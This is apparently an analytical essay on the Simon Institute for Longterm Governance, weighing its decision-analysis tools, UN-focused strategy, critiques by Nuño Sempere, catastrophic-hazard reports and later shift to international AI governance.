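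MCDA is useful because it makes people's judgements explicit. A minister who prefers the clinics and an adviser who prefers the stockpiles may discover that they agree on every score and differ only on how much extreme risk should count. Without the exercise, they might have spent the meeting arguing about the price of vaccines. But MCDA can't establish whether 0.3 or 0.4 is the right weight, or make people care about the future. If the ministry had left extreme risk off the list and kept the other two weights in proportion, the clinics would have won by about 7.4 to 4.3, and the result would have looked just as rigorous.

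The weights also need more care than I gave them in my example. The UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, updated in May 2024, says analysts must not set weights by importance alone. They use "swing weighting", in which the group considers how far apart the best and worst options are on a criterion and how much that difference matters. For example, safety is very important in a family car, but it should have little weight in choosing between cars that are about equally safe.

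Swing weighting could give catastrophic risks too little weight, because a valuable reduction in risk may look like a tiny swing. Shulman and Thornley valued a reduction of only 0.2 percentage points in yearly pandemic risk at billions of dollars. Workshop participants could easily see that small a change, decide that the options hardly differ, and give the criterion almost no weight.

Under the guidance, analysts should test how sensitive a ranking is to its weights. In its example, one option leads another by 85 to 78.5. When the analysts shift ten percentage points of weight onto the criterion with the largest swing, the second option leads by 83 to 82.5. The suggested response is to discuss the trade-off further and perhaps take both options forward.

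The choice of method can matter as much as the weights. Stauffer said that MCDA includes more than 60 methods and that one of its main limitations is that different methods give different results.

### MCDA in government

Governments do use MCDA, within limits. The UK government's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), its guidance on appraising spending proposals, allows officials to use MCDA with an expert facilitator to narrow a long list of options. Officials then compare the shortlisted options in detail using cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis, which normally counts only effects on UK residents. An option that protects the whole world could therefore do well in the MCDA but lose most of its advantage at the next stage.

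Time is another obstacle. The UK government's guidance calls MCDA time- and resource-intensive, and recommends at least half a day for the scoring workshop for all but the simplest cases. Stauffer suggested a quick version for busy bureaucrats and technical officers, but doubted it would suit politicians. A quick version could easily become the simple "weighting and scoring" that the UK government advises against because it lacks an objective basis.

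Much of the recent research comes from healthcare. Mercati, Vassallo and Donnaloja (2026), in *Multicriteria decision analysis in the Italian healthcare context*, found 19 Italian studies, 16 of them published after 2017. Most concerned which treatments to cover, reimburse or fund. Sánchez-Martínez et al., in *Design of a multiple criteria decision analysis framework*, developed a scheme for a Spanish regional health service that had no formal procedure for buying expensive new technologies. Managers, health professionals and the public ranked the criteria similarly, placing the need for a treatment and its outcomes near the top. But Sánchez-Martínez et al. say the service would have to use the scheme in a real decision to learn how effective it is.

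Researchers have applied MCDA more widely since Stauffer's review, but their studies don't show that it leads to better decisions. Healthcare is also a relatively easy case, because a drug usually comes with data from trials on patients. Nobody has comparable data on how much a new treaty would reduce the risk of an engineered pandemic.

### Serious games

The main attraction of a serious game is fast feedback. An official who helps write a pandemic plan may wait twenty years to find out whether it works, but in a simulation she can find out the same afternoon. Stauffer hoped that a game about biological risks would give people a sense of how likely and severe different disasters are before anyone discussed policies with them.

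Games seem better suited to teaching severity than probability. A pandemic exercise always includes a pandemic, so players experience how bad one could be without learning whether to expect it once in ten years or once in a thousand. The feedback also comes from the designers' assumptions, so if the designers are wrong about how governments would react to an outbreak, players will quickly learn the wrong lesson.

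The newer evidence on learning is encouraging, but it has little bearing on government. *Effectiveness of Digital Serious Games on Knowledge and Attitudes*, a meta-analysis from April 2026, combined 40 randomised trials with 8,764 participants. Digital games improved people's knowledge of public health and their attitudes to it more than traditional or non-interactive teaching did. The effects were larger for adolescents and when the games were played over several sessions. The meta-analysis did not test whether in-person simulations change what diplomats do at work.

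*Gaming the unknown*, a January 2026 study of a game about uncertainty, says that relatively inexperienced students may show more learning than seasoned professionals would, because experience shapes how people decide. Classroom results could overstate the benefit to senior officials. Officials are also hard to recruit. The institute's own three-hour pandemic exercise was difficult to run because diplomats were busy and many would have needed security clearance.

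### Resistance and a gap in knowledge

When Stauffer pitched training at the United Nations, some staff asked what evidence supported it, and became very interested when they heard that people had used MCDA for decades. Some diplomats told him instead that policymaking is too complex to control, so it is better to let go and "network, network, network". Stauffer found this a bit cynical and said that the attitude isn't found in every policymaking system. One of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees had a similar view, and blamed turf battles and mission creep for the failure of any "lovely system" that reformers might design.

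The diplomats have a point, because one delegation can't make the others accept its proposal, however carefully it weighs its options. But it still has to decide what to propose, and it can do that well or badly. The diplomats' advice to network also fits Stauffer's preference for insider strategies, so the disagreement is mostly about whether contacts are enough.

After its first year, the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance reported in 2022 that many policy actors understood risk distributions "even less than we initially thought". These policy actors wondered why anyone would focus on unlikely events when so much already happening also seemed dangerous.

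Suppose floods kill 5,000 people every year, and each year there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a pandemic that kills 100 million. Pandemics would then kill 100,000 people a year on average, twenty times as many as floods. But in 999 years out of 1,000 there would be no pandemic, and an official who prepared for floods would look wiser than one who prepared for pandemics.

The Simon Institute's guide turns this into a rule: look for the worst cases, even if unlikely, because preventing them will prevent most of the possible harm. That is true only when rare events cause most of the expected harm. If the same pandemic had a one-in-a-billion chance of happening each year, it would cause an average of one death every ten years, and the ministry should worry about the floods instead. To apply the rule, an official needs at least a rough estimate of the probability and has to know how to use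 it.

The institute based its 2022 finding on its impression from its own work and didn't publish test scores. But the finding complicates the claim that policymakers mainly need help using information they already have. Some apparently lacked a basic piece of knowledge, which is a case for ordinary teaching. The institute concluded that understanding would require sustained contact with policymakers, or common reference points such as the experience of COVID-19 or an agenda that governments had agreed on.

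## The case for working through multilateral bodies

When governments want to agree on an agenda for the whole world, they usually do it through the United Nations, and Stauffer's institute set up in Geneva to be close to those discussions. Stauffer and Seifert gave their reasons in the founding announcement, and a year later the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance restated some of them more strongly. The argument has five premises:

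1. Reducing catastrophic risk is a global public good that extends across generations. Everyone benefits, including people not yet born, whether or not they paid for it, so states supply too little.
2. No single country can make humanity safe from any of the key risks.
3. Multilateral bodies help states coordinate. They circulate information, offer neutral places to meet, and develop norms, standards and law.
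4. Longtermists had neglected these bodies, because their policy organisations worked mostly on national policy in the United States and Britain.
5. Almost every government has a mission in Geneva, so a small organisation there can reach most of the world.

The neglect of multilateral bodies and the ease of access to them support the plan only if these bodies can achieve something, so the case depends mostly on the claim about coordination.

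### Public goods and weak links

Suppose a country can spend $10 billion on a safeguard that is worth $1 billion to each of 20 countries, itself included. The total benefit is $20 billion, but the country that pays loses $9 billion, so it probably won't build the safeguard. If all 20 countries built such safeguards, each would pay $10 billion and receive $20 billion. But each could still gain another $9 billion by quietly dropping out and relying on the other 19. States therefore need a way to make agreements and to notice when a country breaks them.

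Treaties alone don't give governments a reason to count benefits to later generations. Suppose a safeguard costs $30 billion and is worth $1 billion to each of the 20 countries in this generation and in each of the next four. Its total value is $100 billion, but people now alive would get only $20 billion of that, so governments that cooperated perfectly on behalf of their present citizens would still turn it down. A multilateral body can help with the conflict between countries, but its member governments still answer to people now alive.

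Public goods also differ in whose effort counts. If one country deflects an asteroid, everyone is safe, so the world's protection depends on the strongest contributor. With smallpox it depended on the weakest, because as long as one country still had the disease, all the others had to keep vaccinating. If q₁ to qₙ are the countries' efforts, then

protection from an asteroid = max(q₁, …, qₙ)

protection from smallpox = min(q₁, …, qₙ)

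Engineered pandemics are closer to smallpox. Suppose ten countries can engineer a dangerous pathogen. In nine of them the yearly chance of a catastrophic leak is 0.1%, and in the tenth it is 2%, for a total of about 2.9%. The total falls to 2.4% if the nine careful countries all halve their risk, and to 1.9% if only the careless one does.

Stauffer, Seifert and Ammann argue in their workshop slides, *International Policymaking for Longtermists*, that the great powers are not the only countries that matter, because an event in a small country may grow into a global catastrophe. This weakest-link argument is right about pathogens, since the tools for making them are likely to spread. But a country can only be the weakest link if it has the dangerous technology, and very few countries can build the most advanced AI.

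Even if no single country can make the world safe, one country can still do a great deal. By Shulman and Thornley's figures, the United States could justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on prevention without other countries' help.

### Sempere's objections

In 2022 the forecaster Nuño Sempere offered the institute what he called an "overly negative and perhaps inaccurate comment" on its first-year review. His main question was whether the UN matters.

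He challenged the premise that multilateral bodies are what help states coordinate by citing New START, the 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, which the two countries made outside any UN framework. This is a fair criticism of the UN as a source of arms control. However, Stauffer and Seifert had also claimed that multilateral institutions make two-party deals easier by providing neutral ground. American and Russian negotiators did do much of their work in Geneva, but two governments that want to talk can find a neutral city without the UN's help.

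Sempere's other evidence on this point was the small budget of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put it at $1.4 million a year, less than the budget of an average McDonald's restaurant. Sempere took this as a sign of the UN's incompetence. It may reflect more on the member states, which decide what to pay, and the public-goods argument predicts this kind of underfunding. But it also shows that states can create a multilateral body and still undersupply the good it was meant to provide.

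The workshop slides include a similar objection. They list the UN's total budget as about 50 billion, against 80 billion for Switzerland and 4.8 trillion for the United States. Their replies are that nothing else can replace instruments such as treaties, and that the UN's weakness leaves room for improvement. The first reply is better, because any failing organisation has room for improvement, and the question is whether a handful of outsiders can improve it.

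Sempere added that the United States is often reluctant to work within UN structures. This especially weakens the case for norms and law, because a rule does little to reduce a risk if the country creating most of that risk ignores the rule.

He also doubted that every key risk needs broad cooperation. He thought the world might be in a decent position if the United States, China "and maybe the UK" avoided something as reckless as an AI arms race. This is consistent with the premise, but it undermines the inference from "no single country" to "nearly all of them", which the institute needs to justify working through the UN.

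His last objection was that the institute worked mostly through collaborations, so he couldn't tell how much it had added itself. Suppose a workshop worth $90,000 would collapse without any one of three organisations. Each can truthfully say that $90,000 depended on it, and the three claims add up to $270,000. The Shapley value, which Sempere mentioned, avoids this by averaging what each participant adds over every order in which they could have joined. Here it gives each organisation $30,000. The institute had estimated its impact by asking what would have happened without it, a method prone to this kind of double counting.

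Sempere found the work on the UN's agenda promising, and thought a grant made sense for a funder willing to back many long shots for a few big successes. Seifert thanked him for "very reasonable critiques" and said he had meant to answer in depth, but that it was never the best use of his time. He pointed to the institute's blog, conceding that it was written for a UN audience and that Sempere might "understandably remain on the fence". Sempere later wrote that he hadn't been exactly wrong, but had shown too little respect for how hard it is to run an organisation, and that he would now give such feedback privately.

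The objections about substance therefore went unanswered in that exchange. The slides do address the worry that nobody can trace the effects of this kind of work, with the argument that a lack of evidence is no reason not to engage. That is true, but a lack of evidence doesn't support engaging either, and the same slide includes the caveat that there is "still a lot to learn" about whether the work is worthwhile.

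### From Our Common Agenda to the Declaration

The UN process that excited both Sempere and the institute began on 10 September 2021, when Secretary-General António Guterres published *Our Common Agenda*, a set of proposals for the organisation's future. In a summary for effective altruists, *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)*, finm and ab (2021) explained that the report used the terms "existential risk" and "long-termism". It proposed a special envoy for future generations, a declaration on their behalf and a global risk report every five years. It also suggested reviving the UN's Trusteeship Council, which had been idle since 1994, to deliberate on behalf of future generations. The report looked ahead to about 2100, a short horizon by longtermist standards.

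The institute judged 17 of the report's 69 proposals directly relevant to longtermist goals. It said the Secretary-General's office had asked it to contribute, and it planned a briefing on existential risk for the advisory board developing the proposals.

finm and ab warned that ambitious talk in diplomacy usually fails to become action. They had a discouraging precedent. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a declaration on responsibilities towards future generations in 1997, and they found no sign that it had changed anything.

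World leaders met for the Summit of the Future in September 2024, a year later than planned. They adopted a Pact for the Future, and with it the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024). Its preamble defines future generations as those "that do not yet exist", which excludes today's young people. Ord had urged the drafters of *Our Common Agenda* to make this distinction. But the preamble also calls investment in peace, sustainable development and human rights "the most effective way" to safeguard future people. The UN already had those goals, so a government could endorse the passage without changing what it does.

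Progress since then has been mixed. The states only "took note" of the proposal for a special envoy, which in diplomatic language means they did not reject it. *Future Generations in Global Governance* (Tilbury, 2026) reports that the UN's budgetary committee declined to fund the post in June 2025. The United Nations' *Paragraph 32(a)*, part of an online progress tracker, lists the appointment as "temporarily on hold", but marks one milestone as completed because officials have written the envoy's terms of reference. The United Nations' *Paragraph 31* lists a network of staff responsible for future generations across UN agencies as in progress, with a deadline of June 2026. The General Assembly will review the whole Declaration in 2028.

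Tilbury, a former commissioner for future generations in Gibraltar, sees more progress in Brussels. In March 2026 the European Commission adopted a strategy on fairness between generations, which it presented as its contribution to the Pact. The strategy provides for foresight, impact assessments and an index of inequality across generations. It changes how the Commission says it will make policy, and suggests that UN wording can help officials elsewhere. But much of it concerns housing, jobs, education and inheritance, with little if any attention to engineered pandemics or nuclear war. The Commission might also have adopted something similar without the UN.

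The institute's contribution is even harder to determine. The Stimson Center's *Preparing a UN Declaration on Future Generations* (2023) lists institute staff member Malou Estier among many contributors, including people from the School of International Futures, the Legal Priorities Project and the International Chamber of Commerce. Sempere's question about credit applies to all of them.

### The 24-month test

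Stauffer and Seifert gave the institute until mid-March 2023 to show the first signs of impact, after which its governing board would decide whether it had succeeded. Ralph Hertwig, a psychologist on the board, said the board had to work out whether the founders "are visionary, entirely naïve, or full of cognitive biases". The founders expected surveys and case studies to show that policymakers used the institute's tools and understood catastrophic risks better, that longtermists understood international policymaking better, that individuals had improved their career plans, and that the institute's research could pass peer review. Seifert admitted that these measures were fuzzy because they hadn't yet established baselines.

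In its first year the institute ran 18 events, published 14 texts, drew 504 attendees and built a database of 270 key contacts. These figures measure activity. The institute also tried to estimate the value of its work, but called the results "at best, educated guesses". Its most precise figure is for a dinner it organised for biosecurity researchers and diplomats during a meeting on the Biological Weapons Convention. The dinner cost $6,000 to $7,000, including staff time, and a longtermist grantmaker said they would have paid about $50,000 for it. That figure is a sympathetic funder's guess at the dinner's value and doesn't show what the diplomats did afterwards.

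The research met the founders' criteria, since a journal had accepted one paper. There was some testimony that researchers had learned how diplomacy works, and a few people had changed their career plans. The review included little about whether policymakers used the tools, which was the criterion closest to the institute's purpose. COVID-19 had moved most of its events online, a disadvantage for an organisation that relied on meeting people. The board evidently let the institute continue, since it was still operating after March 2023.

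Funders were cautious at first. The institute asked EA Funds, a grantmaker in effective altruism, for about $600,000 across six proposals and received $46,000. Funders worried mainly about its short record of doing policy work without causing harm, and some thought an organisation would be harder to shut down than work by two individuals. The institute raised about CHF 144,000 (roughly $156,000) that year. By July 2022, the EA Forum listed grants of $820,000 from the Future Fund and more than $380,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Open Philanthropy has also recommended $1,461,194 over two years, under its programme on risks from advanced AI. These grants show that longtermist funders came to trust the institute, but they aren't evidence that governments changed course.

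### Two reports on catastrophic risk

In the first year, after a workshop that the institute ran with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) and the International Science Council said they wanted to understand global catastrophic risks better. Sempere called this "extremely non-committal" and asked what it would lead to, but by 2023 it had led to a joint report.

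The institute had already written another study for UNDRR, *Existential risk and rapid technological change* (2023), as part of a review of the Sendai Framework, the UN's agreement on reducing disaster risk from 2015 to 2030. The study, which concentrates on biotechnology and AI, argues that the risks of new technologies used to be small compared with their benefits but no longer are, and that governments are struggling to keep up. Its most useful point for a diplomat may be that existential risk and technological hazards already fall within the Sendai Framework. Officials who accept this legal argument can start work without a new treaty.

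The joint report *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, September 2023) identifies hazards that could escalate into a global catastrophe. The team started from a catalogue of 302 hazards that UNDRR and the International Science Council had compiled, then reviewed the literature, consulted experts and used 254 responses to a survey of specialists. Ten hazards qualified, including pandemics, nuclear winter, volcanic gases and harmful algal blooms. The team treated climate change and AI separately, as processes that create or worsen other hazards. AI could help someone design a pathogen, for example, or speed up a military crisis.

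The report then matches ten features of these hazards with ten weaknesses in how governments handle them. Hazards that grow exponentially expose poor preparation, as when the World Health Organization was slow to recognise the West African Ebola outbreak of 2014, which killed more than 11,000 people. Hazards from new technology expose rules that lag behind it. In 2011, two research groups made bird flu more transmissible between mammals, and the argument over how to regulate such work began only afterwards. Stauffer and colleagues conclude that governments should give priority to the hazards most likely to escalate, even when others are more frequent, and look for "circuit-breaker" measures that stop a disaster growing.

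This is sensible, and emergency planners can use the focus on escalation even if they find talk of extinction strange. But the report doesn't say how likely each hazard is, so algal blooms and hazards from internet-connected devices appear on the same list as nuclear winter. Its example disasters also all fell short of a global catastrophe, as it acknowledges, and governments might fail differently in a much larger disaster.

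The institute paid for the literature review and the survey, so its contribution is unusually clear here. The UNDRR and the International Science Council later commissioned a further review that builds on the report. This progression from a workshop to a report to more research is good evidence that a small group can influence what a UN office studies, although neither report commits any government to anything.

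### The turn to AI

In 2022 the institute still preferred to work on risk in general, partly because focusing on specific threats might make it look partisan. According to its profile on Digital Watch, it narrowed its work to AI governance in 2023 because it considers AI one of the most consequential technologies of our time. It also became more willing to make recommendations. It responded to drafts of the Global Digital Compact, the agreement on digital technology that states adopted along with the Pact for the Future. In 2025 it advised on the design of two bodies that came out of the compact, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

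This choice is in some tension with the weakest-link argument, which supports near-universal bodies less for frontier AI than for the other risks the institute had worked on, because so few countries can build it. Stauffer has since relied more on a different argument. In *Interview with Maxime Stauffer* (Xiao, 2026), a Fudan University interview that evidently dates from 2025, he said that AI governance needs shared science, a global system for verifying safety, and a way of spreading the benefits. He considered UN efforts more legitimate than those of the G7 or the OECD, which rich countries dominate. Poorer countries, he said, will have to rely on other people's models, including unsafe ones.

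That is a good reason to give these countries a say, but a legitimate body isn't necessarily a capable one. Stauffer acknowledged that only about 2% of the UN system's publications concern science and technology, and that most member states have no tradition of governing advanced technology.

By May 2026 he had moved closer to Sempere's view of who matters for safety. In *Global AI Governance Should Distinguish Frontier Safety from Local Deployment Adaptation*, Stauffer (2026) argues that China and the United States set the global baseline and should take responsibility for the safety of the most advanced systems, while other countries adapt AI to local conditions. This position is more defensible than the general claim of 2022. Under it, the UN still has plenty to do on deployment, science and access, but the two governments are now mainly responsible for the most dangerous part of the problem.

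The UN has made progress on the first of Stauffer's three needs. The scientific panel exists, and the Global Dialogue held its first meeting in Geneva in July 2026. Hendrix (2026) reports in *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI* that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic addressed the Security Council in September, along with the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio. These efforts give governments information and a place to talk, but they don't let anyone inspect a laboratory. Chesterman and Hall (2026) call for a stronger international agency in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, because they think AI is too important to leave to a few companies or powerful states. Those states may prefer other arrangements. Wyckoff (2026) finds in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the UN forum is advancing, but that China also hopes to build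 an alternative set of institutions.

Sempere's suggestion that a few powers might be enough also remains untested. An agreement between the United States and China would test it, but the G7's Hiroshima Process on AI, one of the smaller efforts Stauffer mentioned to Xiao, can't, because China isn't in the G7. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in 2024 to discuss AI. Stauffer says the talks produced limited results but thinks they should continue.
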